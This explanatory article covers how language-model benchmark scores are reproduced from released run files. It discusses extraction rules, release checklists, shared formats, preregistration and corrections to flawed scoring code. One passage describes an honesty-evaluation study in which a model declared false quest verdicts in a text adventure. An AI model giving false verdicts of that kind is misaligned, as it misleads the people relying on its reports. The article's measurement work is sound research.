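# Rerunning public language-model evaluations from released files, and what registration after data collection can show

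## What an evaluation leaves behind and what it means to reproduce it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give a language model to measure what it can do. Readers usually see the result as a single number, such as the percentage of questions the model got right. That number depends on the choice of questions, the text around them, the model's settings and the program that decides which replies count as correct. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. In *Every Eval Ever*, a project that collects evaluation results in one common format, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap to the harness, the software that builds the prompts, calls the model and records its replies.

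An outsider needs records of the run to check a score like that. "Reproducing" a result can mean several quite different checks, which need different records and catch different mistakes. The easiest way to see why is to follow one question from the file that contains it to the final score.

### One item, from file to score

An invented item in the style of MMLU's anatomy section is "Which bone forms the heel?", with the options A talus, B calcaneus, C navicular and D cuboid, and the reference answer B. It belongs to an item bank, the full set of items from which an evaluation draws, though an evaluation need not use them all. HELM's *Tutorial*, the beginner's guide to a harness from Stanford University, runs the old model GPT-2 on the anatomy and philosophy sections, using only the first ten questions from each. The anatomy score from that run therefore describes only those ten questions.

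The harness turns the item into a prompt by adding an instruction, labeling the options with letters and often putting a few solved examples in front. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, kept one model, five solved examples and 1,000 MMLU questions fixed and changed only the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8% across five orders. One model and five orders are too few to estimate the typical size of the effect, but they show that a copy of the items can't replace a copy of the prompts.

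The harness then sends the prompt to the model with settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and a cap on the length of the reply. Where the model runs also matters. HELM lists three services that host GPT-J 6B, with a warning that results can differ between them, and picks one arbitrarily if the user names only the model. Published results rarely identify the platform. It is missing or "unknown" in 98% of the rows in the collection that Batzner and colleagues assembled.

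Suppose the model replies, "A common mistake is to pick the talus, but the heel bone is the calcaneus, so B." A program then has to extract a letter from this raw output. A rule that takes the first standalone capital letter returns "A" and marks the item wrong. A rule that takes the last one returns "B", and a rule that looks for "Answer:" finds nothing.

Real extraction rules disagree in this way. Verma saved replies by the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and ran three extraction rules over the same text. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases like "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it often extracted a number from the middle of the working. Extraction failures also affect some models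 more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a pattern-matching parser could not read 94.1% of the multiple-choice replies on MMLU from the smallest EuroLLM model, compared with 1.2% from the next size up. Comparing those two models with that parser would mostly measure differences in their formatting.

Some evaluations compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options instead of reading a written reply, so their raw output is a row of numbers. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* presents EleutherAI's harness lm-eval, which picks the option with the highest probability in its multiple-choice tasks. Either method can work. With one Qwen model on MMLU, Verma got between 75.20% and 77.20% from three set-ups that included both methods. A fourth set-up gave 21.10%, which is worse than guessing. It read the letter probabilities at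 a position where, under that prompt format, the answer letter did not reliably appear.

The evaluation leaves a grade for each item, here 1 or 0, and a total. Averaging the grades requires a rule about what to divide by. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a worked example for its harness, Inspect, in its *Scoring Policy*. The model answers one of four items correctly and one incorrectly. On the third, the scoring program crashes. On the fourth, a judge model, meaning a language model that grades the replies, returns an unparseable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because only two items have grades. If the crash had happened earlier, while the tested model was still working, and the evaluator had chosen to grade unfinished work, that item could have counted as wrong, making the accuracy 1/3.

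Evaluation tools record each stage in a different place. HELM writes a folder of files, and Inspect writes a single log with named fields. lm-eval writes one file of results and, if the evaluator requests it, a second file of individual samples.

| What the record holds | HELM | lm-eval | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items used | `scenario.json` | `samples_<task>_*.jsonl` | `samples` |
| Settings of the run | `run_spec.json` | `results_*.json` | `eval`, `plan` |
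| Prompts and raw outputs | `scenario_state.json` | `samples_<task>_*.jsonl` | `samples` |
| Grade for each item | `per_instance_stats.json` | `samples_<task>_*.jsonl` | `samples` |
| Total | `stats.json` | `results_*.json` | `results` |

A "run file" here means the item-by-item record of an evaluation, in any format, containing the prompt, raw output, settings and score. An lm-eval user who leaves sample logging off gets only aggregate scores, not a run file. The extracted answer should have its own field so that readers can tell a wrong answer from one that was extracted incorrectly. Batzner and colleagues' item-level format requires both this field and a record of the extraction method.

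### Four ways to check a score

The easiest check is to recompute the total from the item scores and the rule for combining them, which Inspect has a function for. Recomputing exposes arithmetic errors, items silently dropped from the denominator, and table entries copied from the wrong run. It doesn't check the grades themselves, so if a bad extraction rule marked the heel question wrong, recomputing won't correct that.

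Rescoring goes back one stage and applies the scoring code to the saved raw outputs again. This requires the outputs, the reference answers and the code. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, Inspect can rescore from a log without calling the tested model, and by default it adds the new scores next to the old ones, so a checker can examine the items that two rules score differently. Rescoring lets an outsider find a faulty extraction rule or, with a corrected answer key, the effect of a wrong reference answer. If a judge model did the grading, it has to grade again and may give different grades. Unlike recomputing, which by default runs no code from the log's author, rescoring runs code named in the log, so UK AISI's *Log Files* advises doing it only with logs one trusts.

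Rescoring saved outputs cannot recover an answer that the model had no room to write. When Verma capped replies at eight tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K, because every reply hit the cap. At 1,024 tokens the same model scored 93.18%. Rescoring the short replies would produce the same 0.08%, so fixing the problem requires a rerun, which means giving the same model the same items again and scoring the new outputs. A rerun needs the items, the prompts, the settings, the right version of the harness and access to the same snapshot of the model, meaning a fixed, dated version rather than a name whose underlying model may change. Inspect can export the configuration from a log and use it to start a new run.

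Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the scores item by item with HELM's public results. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, as one would expect if chance plays some part in each reply. On a test of synthetic reasoning, the official record for the model Pythia consisted of empty replies, each with a score of zero, while the rerun produced text and a low score above zero. Recomputing and rescoring would both have confirmed the official zero. The scores on a third benchmark, Entity-Matching, could not be compared because the same instructions had drawn different items after the order of rows changed somewhere in the data-processing software. Anyone planning a rerun should therefore ask for the items themselves as well as the instructions for drawing them.

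Replication means testing the claim behind the number with new items, new models or independently written materials. It requires the least from the original authors, who need only have stated the claim and the method precisely, and it exposes a finding that holds for only one item bank, prompt or model. Verma compared the model Qwen3-14B with a compressed copy of itself. The copy did about as well on MMLU and GSM8K but lost 3.04 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. On a different model, Mistral-7B, the compressed copy scored 3.0 points higher on the same problems. Both differences are small (the Qwen one amounts to five problems), so neither is strong evidence about compression in general. But even if the files of the Qwen run were flawless, the Mistral result would cast doubt on a claim, based on that run, that compression hurts coding most.

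Outside benchmarking, Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, describes similar levels of reproduction for a study that trained 25 small language models on English stories or computer code and compared their internal states with recordings of human brain activity. At the first level, anyone can recompute every reported statistic from a bundle of results in minutes on an ordinary processor. At the second, an outsider regenerates that bundle from the trained models, which requires a graphics processor and the brain data. At the third, the outsider retrains the models, which takes at least ten hours each, and should not expect identical results on different hardware. The second level is only partly possible because Parra released just five of the trained models, one for each training text. An outsider can therefore check the averages over all 25 models but can regenerate the measurements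 for only those five.

### "Reproduced" and "replicated"

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gives badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines a result as "reproduced" when a different team gets it with the same experimental set-up, which in computing means using "the author's own artifacts", such as the original code and data. A result is "replicated" when a different team gets it with a different set-up, using "artifacts which they develop completely independently". ACM used the two words the other way round until May 2020, when it swapped them to agree with other sciences. It left the old badges as they were, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what "reproduced" means today.

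*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) notes that research communities define the two terms in contradictory ways and that some writers see no point in the distinction. Angermeir and colleagues repeated published studies that had used OpenAI's commercial models, with the original authors' code. Their work fell between the definitions because the models could have changed and some of the code needed repair, so the set-up was not the same, but the materials were not independent either. They used the two terms interchangeably.

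Recomputing, rescoring and rerunning all count as "reproduced" in ACM's terms, provided that the rerun uses the same snapshot. The category therefore includes both averaging released grades, which takes a minute, and a full new run, though only the new run measures the model again. A reader told that a benchmark score "has been reproduced" needs to know which of the three was done. Replicating corresponds to ACM's "replicated", but the wording is strict enough to exclude a test that runs new items in the original authors' harness.

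### Plans on record

All four checks start from an analysis the evaluator has already chosen, whereas a registration concerns how that analysis was chosen. A registration is a time-stamped, read-only record of a study that researchers deposit in a registry at any stage of the work. It counts as a preregistration if they deposit the plan before collecting the data or, where the data already exist, before analysing them. VU Amsterdam's *Preregistration*, a university guide, also calls for plans in time-stamped, immutable records. The time stamp shows whether the plan came before the data, and immutability prevents anyone from changing it later. For a benchmark study, the plan might name the items, the models, the extraction rule and the comparison that will support the conclusion.

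Preregistration is meant to separate confirmatory work, which tests a claim the researchers fixed in advance, from exploratory work, which finds a claim in the data. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) call these prediction and postdiction in *The Preregistration Revolution*. The Center for Open Science, which runs a large registry, explains that the same data cannot be used both to generate a hypothesis and to test it. An evaluator who notices that a model did badly on anatomy in one run, and then uses that same run to test whether the model is weak in anatomy, will find that it is. Many good hypotheses come from exploration, and this one may be true, but testing it requires fresh items.

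In practice, the problem is usually subtler. Researchers make many choices in turning raw outputs into a published table, and they could defend many of them either way. Methodologists call this latitude "researcher degrees of freedom". A plan reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. The Center for Open Science gives the example of a study with 100 planned tests, five of which pass the usual threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone would produce about that many, so a paper that discussed only those five would mislead its readers even though every test was in the plan.

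Outsiders can use released files to check whether a number follows from the data, but they need a registration to tell whether the evaluator chose the analysis before knowing the result. Suppose an evaluator tries all three of Verma's extraction rules, picks the highest score, 90.37%, and publishes it with a complete set of files but no mention of the other two rules. An outsider would get 90.37% by recomputing the score or by rescoring the outputs with the released code. The files might not show that the evaluator had also seen 54.59% and 87.87%. A plan that named the last-number rule and was dated before the run would remove the suspicion that the evaluator chose the rule for its score. If the plan were dated later, its author may already have seen the results. A plan with either date would not reveal an arithmetic error.

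## What to release so that someone else can rerun the benchmark

Someone rerunning a benchmark needs to know every choice the original evaluator made that could affect the score. If the release omits one, they can usually still run the benchmark by guessing, but if their score differs, they can't tell whether the guess or the model caused the difference.

### The release list

A full release has twelve parts.

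- Item identifiers and the version of the item bank. A benchmark's name doesn't settle which questions the model saw. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, trace a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH" to MATH-500, a smaller set drawn from that benchmark. Without identifiers, nobody can match two runs question by question. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, paired public results for compressed models with results for the originals and found some pairs with no items in common, although a leaderboard listed both scores.
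- The prompts exactly as the model received them, with the instruction, solved examples and formatting filled in. An outsider who has only the template must rebuild the text and may get it wrong. Singh compared two runs on an item only if the hash of the full prompt was the same in both, and did not accept a matching harness version as a substitute.
- The model snapshot, the provider and the date of the call. "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" can appear in different reports as names for the same model, but only the second identifies a snapshot. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from a group of government institutes, providers may serve one underlying model with different context lengths or numerical precision. If a report gives only a name like "gpt-4", the date helps to narrow down which version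 replied.
- Decoding settings, including the temperature, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts at each item. An outsider who lacks them will probably use the provider's defaults. Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how providers batch requests, so the right settings won't guarantee the same text. They do rule out one explanation for a different score.
- Limits on tokens, time and steps. A rerun with more room can score higher with the same model, as the eight-token cap on GSM8K showed. For agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools, the limit can decide which tasks they finish.
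- All raw outputs, including failures and retries. Rescoring is impossible without the outputs. The failed calls matter too, because a harness that asks again after every unusable reply gives the model extra chances, and a file with only the last reply hides them.
- The extracted answer and the parse status, which records whether the extraction rule found anything. Without them, an unreadable reply and a wrong answer both show up as a zero.
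- The judge model's prompt, version and replies, if a judge did the grading. A different version may grade more strictly. The replies let a reader look for grading mistakes without paying to grade everything again.
- The scoring code at a fixed commit, which is a saved state of a code repository with its own identifier. A link to the latest version stops working as evidence once someone changes a rule, because the same outputs may then give a different total.
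- The software environment, meaning the versions of the libraries and, for a model the evaluator hosts, the software that runs it. In the reruns by Batzner and colleagues, a change in row order was enough to make the same instructions draw different items.
- A manifest, which lists every file with its hash. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a file has changed since the evaluator listed it. The evaluator should keep a copy apart from the files, since anyone able to replace a file could otherwise replace its hash as well.
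- A licence. Without one, other people can read the files but have no clear right to copy, convert or republish them. Singh drew most of a large collection of paired results from a leaderboard archive with no declared licence, and had to report that as a limitation.

### One item's record

Most of this list fits into a single record per item. An invented record for the heel-bone question might look like this:

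```json
{
  "run_id": "anatomy-final-01",
  "item_bank": "anatomy-demo v1.2",
  "item_id": "anatomy-0007",
  "prompt": "Which bone forms the heel? A. talus B. calcaneus C. navicular D. cuboid",
  "model": "example-model-2026-09-15",
  "provider": "example-host",
  "called_at": "2026-11-03T14:22:08Z",
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 256, "timeout_s": 60},
  "attempts": [
    {"status": "timeout", "output": null},
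    {"status": "completed", "output": "A common mistake is to pick the talus, but the heel bone is the calcaneus, so B."}
  ],
  "extraction": {"rule": "first_capital", "status": "parsed", "answer": "A"},
  "reference": "B",
  "judge": null,
  "score": 0,
  "scoring_commit": "4e1c9a7"
}
```

The reply in this record is correct but scores 0 because the run used the first-capital rule. The status "parsed" doesn't reveal the error, since it means only that the rule found a letter. A reader who has the raw output next to the extracted answer will see the error immediately. The record also shows that the first call timed out, so the score comes from the second.

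The `judge` field is empty because the grading was rule-based. If a model had done the grading, the field would hold that model's snapshot, prompt and reply. The environment, the manifest and the licence apply to the whole release, so the evaluator needs to record them only once.

### Shared formats

Evaluators can use the existing fields in Every Eval Ever, the format from Batzner and colleagues. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes its four blocks of metadata, which cover who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to read the score. Item-by-item outputs are optional, and contributors may leave fields blank because the project prefers an incomplete record to none. Nobody can delete a submitted record or quietly overwrite it, so conflicting scores for the same model stay visible.

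OpenEval's developers built it to support the argument of *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). It is organized by item and holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each entry contains the original question and, for every response, the input the model received, the generation settings, the output and the scores. A reader can compare the original question with the input to see what the harness added.

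The harnesses' own logs are the third option.

| Format | One record covers | Useful for a rerun | Gaps to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | A model's results on a benchmark | Platform, settings, who ran it, meaning of the score | Item-level data optional, blanks allowed |
| OpenEval | An item and all responses to it | Input as sent, output, reason the reply stopped, judge's name and checklist | No fields for call date, code commit or retries |
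| Inspect log | A run | Settings, prompts, outputs, grades, code revision | Revision is not enough if the code had unsaved changes |
| HELM folder | A run, over several files | Settings, prompts, outputs, grades | `stats.json` alone gives only totals |
| lm-eval files | A run | Settings and totals | Prompts and outputs only if the user asks for them |

A record can follow a shared format and still be too vague for a rerun. OpenEval's published example names the judge as "gpt-4o", which doesn't identify a snapshot, and gives only the time the record entered the repository, not the time of the model call. An evaluator who uses OpenEval should therefore publish the original logs too. Every Eval Ever provides converters from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect, so publishing both the native log and a version in a shared format takes little extra work, though a converter can't restore anything the harness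 didn't save.

### A release from July 2026

Bronder (2026) published most of the items on the list for *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, a study of how much the design of an honesty test changes its result. The language model GLM-5.2 played a text adventure and eventually had to declare its quest complete, unreachable or, in later versions, not yet decidable. Another model, Haiku 4.5, narrated the game and turned the player's sentences into game commands. The game software could check whether each quest was possible, so it could score the verdicts without a judge model.

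Bronder put the code, decision rules and hash manifest in a GitHub repository, and put the logs and a copy of the manifest on Zenodo, a public archive for research data. The paper reports 560 games, and the logs take up 47 megabytes. To check the results, a reader downloads the logs, runs one command to compare their hashes with the manifest on GitHub, and then runs the released scripts to recompute the tables. Some table cells are sums or subsets of the scripts' output, so the repository also includes instructions for computing each cell.

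With the logs, a reader can check how Haiku interpreted the player's words as well as the arithmetic. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and Haiku recorded that the player had halted and declared the quest complete. The logs keep the player's words beside the resulting command, which a file of verdicts alone would not, so Bronder could review all 256 games in the final series that ended with a verdict. In eight of them Haiku had supplied the ending itself, and three more were unclear.

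The invalid games also mattered. Two figures in Bronder's earlier notes failed to reproduce, and the paper replaces them with recomputed ones. One was a count of the player's evidence-gathering moves in 60 games, two of which were invalid. The count is 187 with the invalid games and 181 without them, so a reader needs all 60 logs to check both numbers.

Rerunning the experiments would be harder than recomputing the paper's numbers. Inspect, the harness Bronder used, writes the code revision into each log, and a flag showing whether the code had uncommitted changes. The flag was on for one of the paper's main experiments, in which the player was told how to win and false verdicts fell from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. The revision in that log therefore doesn't fully identify the code that ran, although Bronder thinks the change was most likely in an analysis script. The player model also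 ran on a hosted service. In the next series, Bronder plans to use a local copy and keep its numerical precision and software build constant. Bronder claims that the paper's numbers can be recomputed and that they hold up when checked with independently written code, but makes no claim about new runs.

Before publishing the logs, Bronder read the terms of the three companies whose models had produced text in them: Anthropic, OpenAI and z.ai, which provides GLM-5.2. As Bronder read them on 15 July 2026, all three leave ownership of outputs with the user, and none forbids publishing outputs as research data. However, z.ai restricts using outputs to train or label other models. The release's licence, CC BY 4.0, has no such restriction and lets anyone reuse the material if they give credit. Bronder marked the z.ai files as AI-generated and attached a notice about the company's terms. This is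 one author's reading and not legal advice, but any evaluator who uses a commercial model, including as a judge, may have the same problem, because an open licence on the release does not cancel the terms the evaluator accepted from the provider.

### How often evaluators release this much

Most published results come with far less than this. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a website that collects reported scores and marks what is missing from each report. They chose which fields to check by reviewing 52 papers on evaluation practice, and refined the site through interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The scores come from Every Eval Ever, which had 101,955 results for 5,816 models at the time. Software matches the different names used for each model and benchmark, then checks whether the minimum settings needed for a rerun are reported for every combination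 of model, benchmark and metric.

For an ordinary benchmark, that minimum is only the temperature and the maximum reply length. Agent benchmarks also need the harness, the plan the agent followed and its limits. Even so, 96.5% of 50,461 combinations lacked at least one of these fields. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agent result included the plan or the limits. The remaining 3.5% may still not be ready to rerun, because the check doesn't cover random seeds or hardware.

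A field may be blank even though the evaluator disclosed the setting. Some of the scores come from leaderboards, and a temperature printed in a paper's appendix could easily be left out when the score is copied. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the collection had reports from both the model's developer and a third party. The developers' reports filled in 0.0% of the minimum fields on average, compared with 16.6% for the third parties. Third-party results may more often come from harness logs, which record the settings automatically, while developers tend to announce scores in a table. That could explain part of the difference, but it wouldn't help a reader rerun the developer's test.

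Disagreements between reporters are hard to study because only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold is the same for benchmarks of every size. On HumanEval, five percentage points is about eight of the 164 problems. Without the settings and item-level outputs, nobody can tell chance from a difference in method.

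The live version of the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* site now shows that 78% of combinations have at least one undisclosed setting, which is lower than the earlier figure. It also puts disagreement between parties at 21%. The site gives no reason for either change, but the collection has grown to 134,652 combinations. If the check and the older records haven't changed, about a third of the newer combinations must have complete settings, compared with 3.5% of the older ones. A large batch of results converted from harness logs could account for that difference.

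The coalition may instead have changed the check, since the site now calls the fields "output length" and "decoding". The evidence slightly favours growth in the collection as the explanation. IBM Research reports that, in an Every Eval Ever collection of about 230,000 results, providers disclosed settings such as temperature less than 25% of the time. That fits the live site, where decoding settings are missing from 76% of combinations, much better than the 93.9% in the paper. If growth is the explanation, the drop reflects which results joined the collection more than any change in evaluators' habits.

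Item-level outputs that a claim depends on seem to be released even less often than settings. Singh audited claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, drawn from research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation. Sixteen claims met the rules Singh had registered beforehand. None came with item-level outputs for the tasks behind it. Three came with outputs for other tasks, and thirteen with none. Four also lacked some basic input for a numerical check, such as the number of items or the original model's score, or gave their main evidence only as a chart image.

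Equal accuracy is weak evidence for a claim of this kind. In a separate collection of 1,707 comparisons with public item-level data, Singh found 145 in which the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different items right. The audit shows that no outsider could repeat the audited comparisons from the released files. It doesn't show that any of the claims is false, and, as Singh points out, sixteen sources are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

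### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance on this kind of evaluation, NIST AI 800-2. NIST announced the first public draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The document still appears to be a draft, since the International Network's July 2026 guide links to that first version. In separate advice about agent evaluations, NIST recommends that evaluators share their transcripts, or else information about their configurations and how they reviewed the transcripts.

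The International Network, which brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has a guide with more detailed advice on records. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first guide on best practice. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model's inputs and outputs, and of any judge model's work. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the code commit, the prompt templates, and the inference and scoring settings. They should label each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without labels, an outsider with a folder of twelve runs couldn't tell which one produced the published score.

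These recommendations cover much of the release list, but the guide tells evaluators only to retain the logs and doesn't ask them to publish them. An evaluator could follow that advice fully and still give outsiders nothing to check. The guide also largely sets aside agent evaluations, though it says many of its practices apply to them.

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By the International Network's account, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity (the result is sound on its own terms) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). The code is the only one of the three documents that presents reproducibility as a requirement. But a developer could in principle demonstrate reproducibility to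 a regulator without publicly releasing any files.

### What a release costs

Storage costs little for most benchmarks. Singh puts the item-level outputs for a benchmark of a few thousand items at a few megabytes, and Bronder's 560 games, each with many exchanges, fit in 47 megabytes. Long agent runs will take more space. Making other people rerun everything is much more expensive. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 to reproduce the results in Every Eval Ever, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs.

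A more serious objection is that preparing the files takes work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that the responses already exist once an evaluation is over, so nobody has to pay to run the model again. Someone still has to convert, check and upload the files, but a shared schema with ready-made converters reduces that work. The paper concedes that combining many groups' data also requires someone to keep coordinating the contributions and maintaining the archive.

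This reply works well for an evaluator whose harness saved everything, but it is less convincing for one who discarded the failed calls or never logged the prompts, because those records may not exist. The checking also takes more work than the reply implies. Bronder had to search the repository for passwords and other secrets, review three sets of terms and write a recipe for each table cell. A small team would notice that work, though it is far less than running the study.

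The paper offers less guidance on licences. It recommends release "whenever legally and ethically feasible" and suggests restricted or delayed access where rights are a problem. It proposes the same measures to address the concern that published items will end up in training data. Neither measure resolves a conflict between a provider's terms and an open licence. Bronder's attached notice is a workable but untested solution to that conflict.

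Despite these drawbacks, item-level files can reveal faults that even a perfect rerun would only reproduce. The OpenEval team analysed model results on one task from bAbI, an older benchmark. The task was meant to test simple deduction with questions such as what a wolf named Emily is afraid of. Items that models tended to get right together formed three groups, largely divided by correct answer. In one group of 240 items, the answer was always "sheep". The scores apparently measured, in part, which animal a model preferred to name.

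The effort of reporting can't explain the most common gaps. Adding the temperature and the reply limit to a report takes a minute, yet most of the results that Reuel and colleagues collected lack them. The International Network doesn't say what evaluators who are short of time should release first. It makes sense to start with whatever disappears after the run: the raw outputs, the failed calls, the exact prompts, and the model's version and date. A licence, a manifest and a conversion to a shared format can wait.

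## Recomputing the reported score from run files and scoring code

Recomputing and rescoring should come before any rerun because they need no calls to the tested model, and because new outputs couldn't explain a mistake in the original arithmetic. The full check has six steps.

1. Compute the hash of each file and compare it with the manifest. Hashes also help with material the evaluator can't republish. Singh left the audited sources out of the release but included a script that downloads each one again and compares its hash with the recorded one.
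2. Match the item identifiers to the item bank. Each should exist in the stated version of the bank and occur once in the run file, unless the evaluator planned repeated attempts.
3. Count the rows and compare the count with the stated denominator. The benchmark's official size isn't a safe guide. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set of 500 programming tasks for which GPT-5's published score covers 477, Claude Sonnet 3.7's covers 489 and Epoch's own tests cover 484. Epoch left out 16 tasks that did not run reliably on its systems.
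4. Recompute the total with the stated rule. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, reported that averaging the subject scores on a public leaderboard did not give the posted MMLU total. The leaderboard's staff replied that they processed the results further with code of their own.
5. Run the released scoring code on the raw outputs.
6. List every item whose new grade differs from the released one, and count the changes in each direction separately. If five items go from wrong to right and five from right to wrong, the total stays the same even though the released code did not produce the released grades.

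### Where run files come from

Search-engine researchers have shared files in this way since the early 1990s, through a series of evaluations called TREC. According to *About TREC*, NIST supplies a set of documents and questions, and participants return the documents that their systems rank highest for each question. NIST then pools these lists and has judges assess the documents for relevance. *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023) traces the method to experiments in the 1960s and uses the standard term for a submitted ranking, a "run". The judgments are reusable, so researchers can rescore a run or score a new system without hiring new judges.

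TREC's archive contains most of what is needed to recompute a reported score. NIST's *Runs*, the list for one part of TREC 2017, gives each run's identifier, team, short description and hash. NIST's *Results* shows the output of a common scoring program, `trec_eval`, for each run, so teams don't score themselves with their own code. Under the rule in NIST's *Data* (2000), a document that nobody judged counts as irrelevant. This can be unfair to a system that finds good documents no other system found, but everyone can apply the rule and get the same score.

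The archive is less useful for rerunning the systems. *ir_metadata* (2022) points out that a run file is of little use without its context, and proposes standard fields for describing how a run was made. TREC 2015 had already tried to go further by letting teams link a run to the software that produced it. Teams submitted 79 such "Open Runs", but Voorhees, Rajput and Soboroff call the first attempt unsuccessful in *Promoting Repeatability Through Open Runs*.

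### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 400 arithmetic questions and reports a score of 71.0%, or 284 correct. The hashes and identifiers match. The run file has 388 graded rows and 12 requests that timed out. An outsider runs the released scoring code and gets 73.2%, which is 284 out of 388.

The two scores differ because the code drops the timeouts and divides 284 by 388, while the reported score counts them as wrong and divides 284 by 400. The outsider then reads some of the replies marked wrong and finds that the extraction rule looks only for digits, so it misses "forty-two" when the reference answer is 42. Ten replies gave the right answer in words.

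| Timeouts | Answers in words | Right | Divided by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | Missed | 284 | 400 | 71.0% |
| Dropped | Missed | 284 | 388 | 73.2% |
| Count as wrong | Accepted | 294 | 400 | 73.5% |
| Dropped | Accepted | 294 | 388 | 75.8% |

Dropping the timeouts and fixing the extraction rule have almost the same effect on the total, so a reader can't tell from a recounted score of "about 73%" which change was made. The reader can tell from the list of changed grades, because the new extraction rule changes ten grades and dropping the timeouts changes none.

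Sometimes the arithmetic rules out a denominator even without a run file. A score of 275 out of 388 rounds to 70.9% and 276 rounds to 71.1%, so the reported score of 71.0% can't be a simple percentage of 388 items.

The files can't be used to determine how timeouts should count. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) treat timeouts and server errors as failed measurements and repeat the calls, but they count a malformed reply from a completed call as the model's failure. This policy is sensible because a provider's outage is little evidence of how well the model does arithmetic, but it requires new calls. With the original extraction rule, repeating the 12 requests could give anywhere from 284 to 296 right answers, or 71.0% to 74.0%.

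### Corrections to real scores

Published benchmarks contain errors of both kinds, and these can be much larger than in the example. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases, then rescored saved replies from three models on some of those benchmarks.

The official scoring code for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, leaves out any question for which it has no prediction, so a model can gain by failing to answer. Xiao and Cai asked for answers in a machine-readable format, and Gemma 4 31B failed to produce a usable entry for 53 of 285 questions. The official code gave it 58.02% over the remaining 232, close to Haiku 5.5's 58.63% over all 285. When the missing entries were counted as zero, Gemma fell to 47.23% and Haiku's score didn't change. GPT6 Luna, which had been more than five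 points behind Gemma, moved slightly ahead of it.

The scoring code for LegalBench's numerical tax questions removes decimal points before it reads the amount, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. It accepted only 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each model. Keeping the decimal point raised this to between 83 and 87.

Another four answers per model failed because of the closeness formula. The code accepts a model's answer p if |p/(r + 0.1) − 1| is below 0.1, where r is the reference answer. When the correct tax is zero, an answer of zero gives |0 − 1| = 1 and fails, although an answer of 0.10 would pass. Fixing this as well brought the totals to between 87 and 91.

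The reference answers can also be wrong. In a tax task from the benchmark RuleArena, the program that computed the references left out an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero. Correcting it changed 27 of 300 references. Haiku gained 16 accepted answers and lost one, a loss that would not be visible if only the net gain of 15 were reported. The lost answer had matched the old reference only because its own mistakes happened to cancel out.

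Extraction errors can also create a false finding. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which compares versions of a model before and after further training, used a scorer that took the last option mentioned anywhere in a reply. When a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer often graded an option from the explanation instead. The paper reports that this error gave the further-trained model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, a finding the researchers later withdrew. The effect disappeared when the scorer read the answer from the line where the prompt had asked for it.

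Saved item scores also let researchers test whether a corrected difference between models is larger than chance would explain. *AuditKIT* (2026) found that a better extraction rule changed the apparent ranking of three models, based on 100 unchanged replies from each. Nobody had kept the item scores, so the researchers couldn't compare the models question by question and had to estimate significance from the totals.

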